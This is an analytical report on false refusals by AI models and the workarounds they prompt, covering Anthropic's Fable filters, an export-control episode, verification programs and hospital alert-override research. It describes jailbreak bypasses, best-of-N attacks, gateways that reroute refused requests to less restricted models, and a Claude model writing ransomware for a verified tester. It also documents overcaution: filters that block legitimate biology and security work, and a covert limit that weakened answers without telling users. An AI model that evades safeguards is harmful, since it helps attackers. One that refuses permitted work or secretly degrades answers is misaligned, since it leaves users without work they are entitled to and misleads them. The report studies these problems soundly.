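If the signatories were right, the government had treated something close to ordinary maintenance as a serious failure of the safeguards. They had an interest in the outcome, since many of them work in security and wanted the models back. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). If enough users get past a filter by rewording requests in the same way, the provider or a government may respond with restrictions that also affect people who never tried.

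When an employee uses a personal account, the employer can't see the work. The account's provider can see the request but may not know that it is part of a company's investigation. The employer also loses whatever protection its own contract gives to confidential data. A personal account with the same provider often wouldn't help, because the same filters may apply, but an employee might still open one to protect the company's account. A provider's restriction can sometimes affect a whole organization, and Delangue told Forlini that defenders can't risk having an account flagged in the middle of an incident.

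Switching to another approved provider avoids most of these problems. The employer can see both attempts, and both contracts protect its data, although each provider sees only the requests sent to it. Whether switching works depends on how much the providers' filters differ, and in Ng's case they didn't differ enough, at least for a security review. The June letter argued that several other models had abilities similar to those of Fable and Mythos, so an employee who finds one that will do the work may not lose much capability.

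### Routes a company can set up

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls the time and work lost to refusals a "safety penalty". It recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse, and then either keep a fallback model or switch to one that doesn't refuse. Talos still wants safeguards, but it wants each organization to set its own.

Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how companies organize this work. Talos also describes the Hugging Face case less carefully than Hugging Face did. Talos writes that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but Hugging Face reports no such delay and says the AI analysis saved days. Both could be true, since switching models takes time and the new model might still be much faster than working by hand.

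Counting refusals is sensible, but someone also has to judge a sample of them, because a refusal rate, like an override rate, doesn't show how many of the decisions were right. The rate can also fall because people take their questions elsewhere. An analyst who has learned that the model refuses questions about malware may take them to a personal account from the start, so the company records fewer refusals. Similarly, nurses using barcode scanners can avoid overrides by scanning copies of wristbands.

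One of Talos's suggestions is a gateway, a program that sits between employees and the AI models they use. When a model refuses a request, the gateway sends it to a smaller, less restricted model that the company controls. The company keeps its stronger model for everyday work and needs little new equipment. Talos warns that the two models may interpret the same request differently, and that a local fallback means maintaining two systems.

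A gateway could record each refused request together with the second answer, which would give a company something close to a hospital's override log. But a doctor decides whether to override each alert, while the gateway reroutes refused requests automatically, whether or not the refusal was correct. If an intruder has taken over an employee's account and asks for help with an attack, the gateway supplies the help that the provider withheld. A company could reduce this risk by rerouting requests only from its security team, or by having a person approve each one. The company would also need a way to recognize refusals that the model writes itself, which are unlabeled.

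A company has the most control when it hosts the model itself. It can choose a model that accepts the work and keep confidential data on its own machines. But Talos notes that buying the necessary chips can take months and that most security teams don't have people who know how to run such a model. Hugging Face had the expertise because working with open models is its business. Self-hosting also doesn't guarantee an answer, since some small open-weight models refused to process a large share of real court judgments.

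A security analyst who switches from Fable to GLM-5.2 may lose only a little capability. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8, the older Anthropic model that answers when Fable's filter flags a hacking question. The analyst might therefore get a model about as strong as that fallback, with fewer restrictions.

The provider of the blocked model, however, can no longer see the work. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), an expert warns that an attacker can run GLM-5.2 with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". The provider can't see a legitimate investigation either, so it can't learn that its filter made a mistake or notice if someone inside the company uses the model for something else.

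The company also has to supply safeguards that a provider would otherwise maintain. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but the finding fits what users like about these models. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. For a company that hosts the model, weak safeguards mean fewer false refusals but also less protection against misuse by an employee or intruder.

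Six of the seven best open models in early July 2026 were Chinese, according to Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute think tank. It also reports concerns about censorship, supply chains and counterintelligence when people enter sensitive information. An organization that hosts the model itself, as Hugging Face did, greatly reduces the risk that the information reaches someone else, but the developer could still have built in political bias or a hidden flaw.

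A company without its own hardware can run its chosen model on rented machines. Talos says this avoids the provider's filters if the company has dedicated capacity, which is often scarce. On machines shared with other customers, the filters and the concerns about data may return. Talos also suggests, in what it calls a speculative idea, that companies in the same industry jointly fund and govern a shared model. They would have to agree on safety rules, and an attack on the whole industry would leave them all competing for the same machines.

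### Changes of supplier and contract terms

Refusals can also lead customers to change suppliers. AsiaOne reports fears that American safeguards will drive customers toward Chinese companies. It also reports that the share price of Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.2, had risen almost ninefold since January. But GLM-5.2 is cheaper than its American rivals, so neither its popularity nor the share price shows how many customers left because of refusals.

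The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms, not a model declining a request. A refusal affects one task at a time, and the user may be able to clarify the request or apply for looser filters. A contract term applies even if the model would do the work, and the customer can only negotiate a change or switch suppliers. Counting the dispute as a refusal would wrongly suggest that a more accurate filter might have prevented it.

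US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in cyberspace, is building systems that let its operators switch between models, according to Axios. An official said the models could include some from outside the United States. The stated purpose is to keep up with changing technology, but an organization with such a system could also switch quickly after a refusal or a broken contract.

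### What surveys of unapproved AI use measure

Surveys regularly find that employees use AI tools their employers haven't approved, a practice known as shadow AI. This would include switching to a personal account after a refusal, but employees have many other reasons to use such tools, so these figures alone don't show how often refusals lead to workarounds.

Estimates of how many people use unauthorized AI at work vary widely. In a December 2025 survey of more than 500 healthcare workers for Wolters Kluwer (2026), a publisher of medical information, 17% admitted doing so. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US and found that 49% used unapproved tools, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). In a survey described in HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, 76% of 1,020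 employees used AI tools they had found themselves.

The survey results differ partly because the questions differ. An employee can find a tool without breaking any rule, especially if the employer has no rules. Only 21% of the employees in the last survey said they had clear guidelines for their role. Healthcare workers may also be more cautious than others, or less willing to admit what they do.

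One of the main reasons employees use other AI tools is that their employer doesn't provide one. In that survey, 52% of employees said their employer supplied either no AI tools or only free public ones. Employees whose company provides no AI can't be avoiding its refusals. BBC's *Why employees smuggle AI into work* also mentions people whose IT departments don't offer AI tools. One software engineer in the article prefers to use his own tools first and deal with any trouble later.

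In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 45% of the care providers who used unapproved tools did so mainly for a faster workflow, and 24% mainly because the tools worked better than the approved ones. Refusals might make an approved tool seem worse, but so might a weak model or an awkward interface. These percentages also come from few people. If 17% of about 500 respondents used unapproved AI, that is about 85 people, and only some were care providers.

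Healthcare Dive gives slightly different figures from the same survey, reporting that 27% of providers and nearly 40% of administrators used unapproved tools because these worked better or because their employer had no approved product. Only people who had an approved tool could have been refused by it, and these figures don't separate them from people who had none. Healthcare Dive also notes that Wolters Kluwer sells its own AI product for clinical decisions, so the company has a reason to emphasize demand for better approved tools.

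In a survey reported in the Journal of Accountancy, about 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said these fully met their needs. Excessive refusals could be one reason, but the figures don't separate them from other faults.

Cost is harder to isolate. BlackFog found that 58% of those who used unapproved tools relied on free versions. Their employers may have been unwilling to pay for a better tool, or the employees may not have wanted to pay for one themselves. Either way, the employer's data may be less protected. In the Journal of Accountancy survey, three quarters of those who used unapproved tools admitted sharing possibly sensitive information with them.

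In the same survey, 57% of these employees said their direct managers knew about their unapproved use. But TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that a third of people who used AI for work would avoid telling a manager. About 30% kept their use private because of restrictive company policies or worries about what coworkers would think. A company that punishes all unapproved use may therefore learn less about what its employees are doing, including which tasks its approved model refuses.

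Some people stop using AI for a task altogether. In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, which is owned by the software company SAP, 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done a task by hand (Fortune, 2026). Fortune attributes this mainly to workers' fear for their jobs if the tools work too well. Like the other surveys, this one doesn't estimate what share did so because a tool had refused. Still, it shows that abandoning AI for a task can be common, even though it leaves almost no trace in an AI provider's records.

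### The refusals nobody reports

Calculating how often false refusals lead to workarounds requires knowing how many legitimate requests organizations made, how many of those the models refused, and what people did after each refusal. No public source provides this data for workplaces. Providers can count refusals, but they often don't know which requests were legitimate or what happened afterward. Employers could find out more, but few have reason to publish it.

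Even well-documented cases can't show how common a response is if we don't know how many organizations met a refusal. If 1,000 security teams met one in the same month, and ten switched to an open-weight model while the rest gave up, the public might hear about two of the ten. It might also hear about two if all 1,000 had switched. Ng writes that several security officers have told his team they are frustrated with refusals, but this doesn't show how common the frustration is, because people with complaints are more likely to contact someone who agrees with them.

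The published cases also overrepresent people who found a way to continue. Hugging Face could present its switch to GLM-5.2 as a success. A company would have good reason to keep quiet if a refusal prevented it from analyzing a break-in, or if an employee sent confidential logs to a personal account.

Compliance with a refusal is even less visible, because an analyst may drop the task, do it by hand, or use a weaker answer without telling anyone. Tucker and Edmondson learned how rarely nurses reported problems only because observers were present. Some of the refusals people accept will have been correct, and people have little reason to write publicly about being stopped from doing something they shouldn't have done.

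Researchers could fill part of this gap by surveying employees about the last time a model refused a work task. They would need to ask whether the employer had authorized the task and what the employee did next, with "nothing" and "did it by hand" among the possible answers. The survey would have to be anonymous, since some answers would describe breaches of company policy. Researchers could then compare the answers with a company's refusal records, as hospital researchers compare override logs with patients' charts.

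## How providers have narrowed safeguards and opened verified access

A provider that wants fewer false refusals can make its filters more accurate, permit work it used to block, or loosen the filters for users it has verified. Anthropic did all three between June and October 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and the models that followed it. Fable is the best-documented case because Anthropic published figures or reasons for most of the changes.

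### Broad filters at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the filters lifted. Mythos went only to a small group of organizations that defend important software and infrastructure. Anyone could use Fable, and Anthropic made its filters stricter than it considered ideal so that it could release the model sooner. Flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to the older Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. The filters flagged most biology and chemistry requests.

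Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. Only requests that look clearly safe get through. In signal detection terms, Anthropic lowered the warning threshold and accepted more false alarms in return for fewer misses. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

At launch, the company reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A low average can still mean a large problem for a few people. Suppose an employer's staff hold 1,000 sessions a day, 50 of them by security analysts and biologists. If only those 50 fall back to the weaker model, the rate is 5%, but the analysts and biologists can't complete any session on the model their employer is paying for.

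Independent tests found fallbacks and refusals concentrated in certain kinds of tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

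Vals AI also scored Fable in two ways, first letting Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable refused and then counting each refusal as a failure. Fable's overall score hardly moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Fable must therefore have refused at least 37.6% of those questions, the share Opus 4.8 answered correctly in its place. Most buyers could look only at the overall score and ignore refusals, but a chemistry department that did so would be making a serious mistake.

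Test questions are harder and more technical than most daily work, so these rates don't measure how often working biologists encountered a fallback in June. Anthropic's launch announcement included no rates by occupation.

### A restriction that users could not see

Fable launched with cybersecurity and biology filters that notified users when triggered. Another safeguard limited the model's effectiveness on requests about building advanced AI models without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this limit was disclosed in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

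AI researchers and developers, including some safety experts who usually side with the company, protested within hours. Their main objection was that users could not tell whether an answer had been deliberately weakened. Without a notice, an engineer may build on a poor answer for days instead of trying another model or doing the work by hand. Employers can't count hidden interventions either, so such a safeguard could have a high rate of false positives without anyone outside the provider finding out.

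By June 10, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. According to the company's explanation, which Willison (2026) quotes, people can probe a visible safeguard for its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. The company hid the safeguard because an invisible one could target requests more narrowly and be released quickly with very few false positives. Under the new policy, flagged requests visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and software developers receive a reason for each refusal.

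An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its filters, so visibility had a drawback. It still seems better for professional work, because someone who knows about a false refusal can respond to it.

### The export-control order

While users were asking for looser filters, the US government intervened because it thought Fable's were too easy to bypass. On June 12, three days after the launch, it imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

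The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Most of what the public knows about the reasons comes from the company and the press. By Anthropic's account, the order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had used prompts to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary about the findings.

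People disagree about whether the bypass was dangerous. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research also told Fortune that it wasn't geared toward offensive purposes (Ma, 2026). The security leaders who asked the government to lift the controls called it secure code review.

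Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that it also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic then proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a technique takes an attacker beyond tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. A jailbreak that takes attackers no further than their existing tools gets a 0, regardless of the other factors. Based on Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon technique would probably get that score. Programmers with ordinary debugging tasks got more false refusals because of a bypass that apparently gave attackers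 nothing new.

The episode helps explain why providers build in large safety margins. A false refusal loses the provider some goodwill and perhaps a customer, whereas this bypass took its two strongest models off the market for more than two weeks. In the earlier formula for deciding when a warning is worth heeding, *M* stood for the harm from missing a real danger. For a provider, *M* also includes what a government might do after a miss, even a harmless one, so a company that has been through this will rationally block more than the danger alone would justify.

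Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no provider could release a new one.

### What the filters were meant to block

After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity requests that its filters should and should not stop. It has four categories:

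- **Prohibited uses** give attackers much more than defenders. Examples are ransomware, malware development and hiding from security software. The filters should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual use** covers work that security professionals do every day but that looks like an attack, such as penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
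- **Low-risk dual use** includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests, but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
- **Benign uses** include debugging, log analysis, incident response and working out how a piece of malware functions. The filters are not supposed to block these at all.

Under this list, an analyst who asks what a piece of malware does should get an answer, and any block is a mistake. The blocks that Hugging Face encountered later in July were also mistakes, to the extent that they came from these filters and concerned log analysis. The list is useful because customers can't tell a false refusal from a policy they dislike unless the provider states what it intends to allow.

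### The August rewrite of the biology filter

By contrast, Anthropic deliberately made the biology filter too broad. It launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, reasoning that help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic and that a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the filter by August 7. Staff rewrote the rules for what the filter should allow, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Staff then used the rules to create new training data and retrained the filter. In tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change mostly benefited students, health professionals with clinical tasks, and people with everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means.

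Because the filter covered only biology, Anthropic expected total fallbacks to fall by very different amounts in four products (67%, 55%, 17% and 7%). Dividing each figure by 0.85 gives an estimate of the share of that product's fallbacks that had involved biology, assuming biology fallbacks fell by 85% in each product and nothing else changed.

| Expected fall in all fallbacks | Implied share of earlier fallbacks that involved biology |
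|---|---|
| 67% | about 79% |
| 55% | about 65% |
| 17% | about 20% |
| 7% | about 8% |

In the last product, more than nine in ten fallbacks had some other cause, so most of its affected users would have noticed no change. The "85% fewer" figure was true, but it described only some customers' experience.

Professional biologists gained little as well. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. The company acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The rewrite removed many false refusals for people who had triggered the filter by accident, but most refusals remained for those who work in the field.

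Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests the old and new filters missed, saying only that the new one would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The fall in false positives could come from a better detector or from a higher threshold, which would also let more harmful requests through. Both seem to have contributed, since Anthropic says the filter became better at subtle distinctions and that its boundary moved. If the old filter missed one harmful request in 1,000 and the new one misses one in 100, dangerous misses would have risen tenfold with no change in the 85% figure.

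A hospital committee that saw only how many medication alerts it had switched off wouldn't know whether it had removed the wrong ones. AI providers face a similar choice when they narrow safeguards. That is a reason to publish a miss rate, even though doing so might encourage attackers and the rate depends on which attacks the testers try.

### Fewer blocks on security work

Anthropic changed the cybersecurity filter with the next version of the model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous filters. Requests to do penetration testing, write exploits or search compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model.

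The announcement also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, but some of the missing interventions were correct under the old policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, a task that Fable 5's filters restricted, so some interventions disappeared because the policy changed. The distinction hardly matters to a user with a flaw to fix, but it makes the figure hard to use for judging the filter's accuracy.

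### Changing the answer instead of the filter

OpenAI has tried to reduce refusals by changing how its models respond. It trained earlier models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. This works badly for requests that could serve good or bad ends, because the model has to infer the user's motives. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company introduced "safe completion" training, which assesses the model's answer rather than the user's intent. More helpful answers score higher, and answers that break the safety rules score lower, with larger penalties for more serious violations. The model can therefore explain a subject in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail, or decline and suggest something safer.

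OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared GPT-5 with an earlier model, o3, and compared experimental models that differed in their safety training. Safe-completion training made answers substantially more helpful, and safer on requests with both good and bad uses. When models trained this way broke the rules, the violations tended to be less severe.

OpenAI ran these tests itself and did not examine what people did after a partial answer. Still, the result fits Jordan's finding that models that refuse to write something will nearly always explain the subject. Such an answer would help the analyst who needs to understand an attack, provided it makes clear what was left out, but not a penetration tester who needs a working exploit. A separate filter can still block a request that the model would have handled safely.

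Anthropic also controls output by limiting how customers can use a model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users prompt a powerful model directly. Anthropic's Claude Security product therefore runs Mythos 5 in the background. A customer selects its own code to scan and receives a list of flaws with suggested patches, but can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Security companies are building similar products on the model.

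This lets defenders get the results of a model they aren't allowed to use directly, without applying for access or having a filter block their requests. But it works only for tasks the product's designers anticipated. A company in the middle of a break-in, with unfamiliar malware and a log full of decoys, needs to ask questions they didn't foresee.

### Applying for verified access

Anthropic offers the Cyber Verification Program for such open-ended work. Before October 2026, the program had one level of access, which covered Opus and Sonnet models. The version Anthropic published on October 6 has three levels, all of which also cover Mythos models.

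| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Testing firms and companies' own attack teams | Organizations that test such systems |
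| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Main security conditions | Multi-factor login, and software access keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, control of outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |

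An organization submits one application through an administrator, who gives its legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The applicant also attests that the required security controls are in place. From December 15, 2026, stricter controls for Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and no longer allow long-lived access keys.

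Red Team Access requires more evidence. A company's own attack team has to document the company's security program, such as with a current security certificate, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show its competence through professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. An organization doesn't qualify just because it operates a power grid, since Defense Access is meant to cover most such operators.

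After approval, an administrator usually has to turn on access by assigning it to a role on Enterprise plans or to a particular workspace in the developer console. On the smaller Team plan, it applies to everyone automatically. The upper tiers have seat limits, and every administrator in the console counts as a user. If an organization exceeds its limit, even by one person, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

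Approval covers work on the organization's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate approval for each service, and clients may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Some requests remain forbidden in every tier, including those involving mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference or any stated malicious intent. The program doesn't loosen filters outside cybersecurity, such as those for biology.

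Anthropic also turns applicants down. An earlier October version of its program page lists possible reasons, such as doubts about who the organization is, or a legal environment in which someone could force it to hand over its access. The company is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

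The approach makes sense because a registration number and a record of past security work are much better evidence than a claim of authority in a prompt. If attackers are also rarer among approved users than among ordinary users, refusing an approved user is less likely to be correct, so the provider can reasonably refuse them less often.

### Other programs

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber likewise requires both approval and an administrator who enables the access. Hugging Face joined within days of disclosing its break-in, but OpenAI had caused that emergency, so other organizations may wait longer.

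Biologists have waited longer for verified access. When Fable launched in June, Anthropic promised that in the coming weeks some biomedical researchers would get access to a model without the biology filters. By the time it released Fable 5.1, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, and expected to open enrollment to more scientists soon. Members use Mythos 5.1 with filters designed for professional research, and its other safeguards stay in place. Meanwhile, the researchers helped least by the August rewrite still had to rely on Opus for their main work.

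Enterprise Frontier Safeguards changes how customers' data is stored and reviewed. Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from Fable and Mythos models for 30 days when it launched Fable in June. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, sophisticated misuse can involve many small tasks spread across several sessions and accounts, or someone using stolen login details, so the company can't detect it by checking requests one at a time and then discarding them. Under the new scheme, customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems look for suspicious patterns and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

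The scheme doesn't change how the model behaves, so it won't reduce refusals by itself. But it removes one reason to avoid verified access, which normally requires data retention. It also gives employers flags they previously lacked, which their own staff can check against what colleagues were doing. The flags cover signs of serious misuse, not every refusal, so they can't replace a log of false refusals. Anthropic designed the scheme with more than 100 customers, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that these were a self-selected group of large buyers. A small company may not have anyone to review flags.

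### What users complain about

The complaints are mostly about the conditions of access. In November, techtipsy objected to waiting several days and showing a passport to fix one line of code. Instead of applying, techtipsy used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, on servers in the European Union to confirm the flaw and check the repair. At the time, the target wait for Defense Access was two days, down from seven business days in the October version. Two days is short for routine work but long during a break-in like Hugging Face's, in which the company finished its log analysis in hours. A security team that expects to need access therefore has to apply before a break-in happens.

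Organizations with an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can now keep it inside the program for internal work, so the post's complaint that applicants forfeit any such exemption no longer holds for every organization. The original policy upset customers. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), from the research and advisory company Forrester, warned that the policy overrode zero-retention agreements businesses had already negotiated. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

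Anthropic warns that some users stay blocked after approval. It suggests checking whether an administrator has assigned the access and whether the task falls within the tier. It also acknowledges that its filters still make mistakes on work that the tier allows. A block after approval can therefore have at least three causes, and the employer can fix only some of them.

People who use Claude through another company's product have had particular trouble getting verified access. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complains that most prompts to Opus 4.8 were blocked. Anthropic's application form directed the developer to Cursor, which replied that it was still working on verification and would offer it to large customers first. The October rules let users of such products apply for the two lower tiers, but only if the product's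 maker supplies an enrollment link. Most customers of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, can't join the program yet because it normally requires people at Anthropic to review automated safety flags, which Bedrock doesn't support.

Forrester predicted that the first document most security teams would share about Fable would be a list of prompts for getting around its fallbacks. It offered no evidence that this had happened, and such lists would seldom become public. But the prediction shows how a firm that advises large companies expected competent professionals to react to filters their employer pays for but can't adjust.

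At least one user has complained that verification was too lax. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) is by a security tester whom Claude Code blocked in April over a question about settings in Git, a common programming tool. Anthropic approved the tester within a few days but kept some work, such as writing ransomware, off limits. The tester then asked Claude to write ransomware, and it did. The tester compares the program to the identity checks that banks must run on customers, and asks whether checks this weak would protect a provider in court. The October rules require much more evidence from applicants for offensive work, but they don't include a figure for how often approved users still get help with things that every tier forbids.

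## What a refusal policy can take from the alert evidence

Some of the ways hospitals manage alerts could also reduce false refusals by AI models. Others work only because of who prescribers are and how much a hospital can find out about an override afterward.

### How a refused user differs from a prescriber

Prescribers log in under their own names and hold licenses that a regulator can revoke. A hospital can let them override nearly any alert because it can find out later who did it and ask why. An AI provider often knows only which account sent a request. Campbell and colleagues point out that authorization in real security work is "explicit, auditable, and role-based". A user's claim in a prompt to work in security is explicit, but anyone can type it, and the provider can't audit it or connect it to a role.

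Apart from a few criminals, prescribers don't try to trick alert software into letting them harm a patient, but attackers do pose as defenders and researchers to get help from AI models. Many kinds of legitimate work could explain their requests. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen. To develop captopril, a blood pressure drug, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A weapons program could present its requests as either kind of research.

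Attackers also adapt, whereas two drugs interact the same way whatever a hospital does to its alerts. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, a method Anthropic calls best-of-N jailbreaking. When a provider loosens a filter, attackers may start sending requests that it no longer blocks.

A bad override usually injures one patient, for whom the prescriber is responsible. Help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon could harm a great many people with no connection to the user or the employer, so an employer that counts only its own lost hours will tend to conclude that the provider refuses too much. Hospitals can also learn from injuries that happen fairly often, while a provider can't wait for a biological attack to find out that its filter was too loose.

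A user refused by one AI model can often open another within a minute, and so can an attacker, but a doctor who is tired of alerts can't send the order through another hospital's software. According to Cisco Talos, state-sponsored groups banned by the leading providers moved to self-hosted models.

Hospital researchers can open a patient's chart to see what followed an override, although few have done so. An AI provider rarely learns what a user did with an answer or after a refusal, and its staff may not see the request. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations it retains. A small group of approved reviewers can read them only in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag.

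A provider has reason to refuse more readily than a hospital would warn, because attackers can disguise themselves and outsiders can be harmed. But it also has reason to refuse less, because legitimate users can easily leave and take their work where the provider can't see it.

### Reviewing refusals and narrowing the rules

A company could review its refusals much as hospitals review overrides, by having two people who know the work judge a sample every month. A random sample would show how common false refusals are, and a few extra cases from the teams that get the most refusals would help find the causes.

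Such reviews can lead directly to changes. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* used a review of overrides to propose 14 ways to refine the alerts, and advised the hospital to turn off four of them. The researchers expected this to eliminate 32% of the irrelevant alerts.

The review may work less well for refusals than for medication alerts because the reviewer has to judge the user's purpose, which the text often doesn't show. A provider's reviewer would approve a harmful request with a good cover story. The employer can ask the person who wrote the request, so it is much better placed to review refusals, though it may be too generous to its own staff. Neither kind of review reveals harmful requests that the model answered.

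When a review finds that a category of refusals is mostly false, the obvious next step is to narrow or retire it. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center did this for alerts through a program called Clickbusters. In two three-month rounds, volunteers reviewed 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts. They removed some, left others alone, and changed when the rest appeared or who saw them, according to *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (VUMC News, 2022). The program's sponsors or a clinical committee decided whether to accept each recommendation.

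Weekly alerts fell by 15%, or more than 70,000. Only about 43,000 of the original 488,000 had interrupted anyone, so a good part of the reduction must have been in passive notices. McCoy and colleagues counted alerts and clicks but did not count injuries.

Experts may not agree on which alerts to remove. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked 18 physicians and six pharmacists about the 24 interaction alerts that a Dutch hospital's prescribers often overrode, and whether each could safely be turned off for everyone. No alert got more than 13 of the 24 votes for turning it off. One common reason for turning an alert off was that it was well known, but a surgeon may not know a warning that every cardiologist knows. The disagreement supports narrowing an alert by specialty instead of removing it everywhere. Similarly, a refusal that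 is almost always wrong for the security team may be right for the sales department.

The 2026 rewrite of Fable's biology filter shows that a provider can narrow a category in which most flags are false positives. When a hospital removes a bad alert, nobody tries to exploit its absence, but some people will try to get harmful requests past a narrower filter, so the provider has to test it against such attempts.

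A refusal policy can also borrow a testing method from one hospital. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where staff often run a new alert silently for a few weeks before anyone sees it. An AI provider could run a proposed filter silently alongside the current one and review only the requests on which the two disagree. This would show how the new filter handles current traffic, but not how attackers would respond to it.

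The interviews also suggest why bad rules stay in place. The committees that govern alerts at Brigham were reluctant to add new ones but seldom changed or retired old ones. One member said the hospital strongly favored the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". Another blamed fear of a safety incident or a citation from the hospital's accreditor. An information systems employee considered an alert really good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. AI providers have similar incentives, as the export-control order showed.

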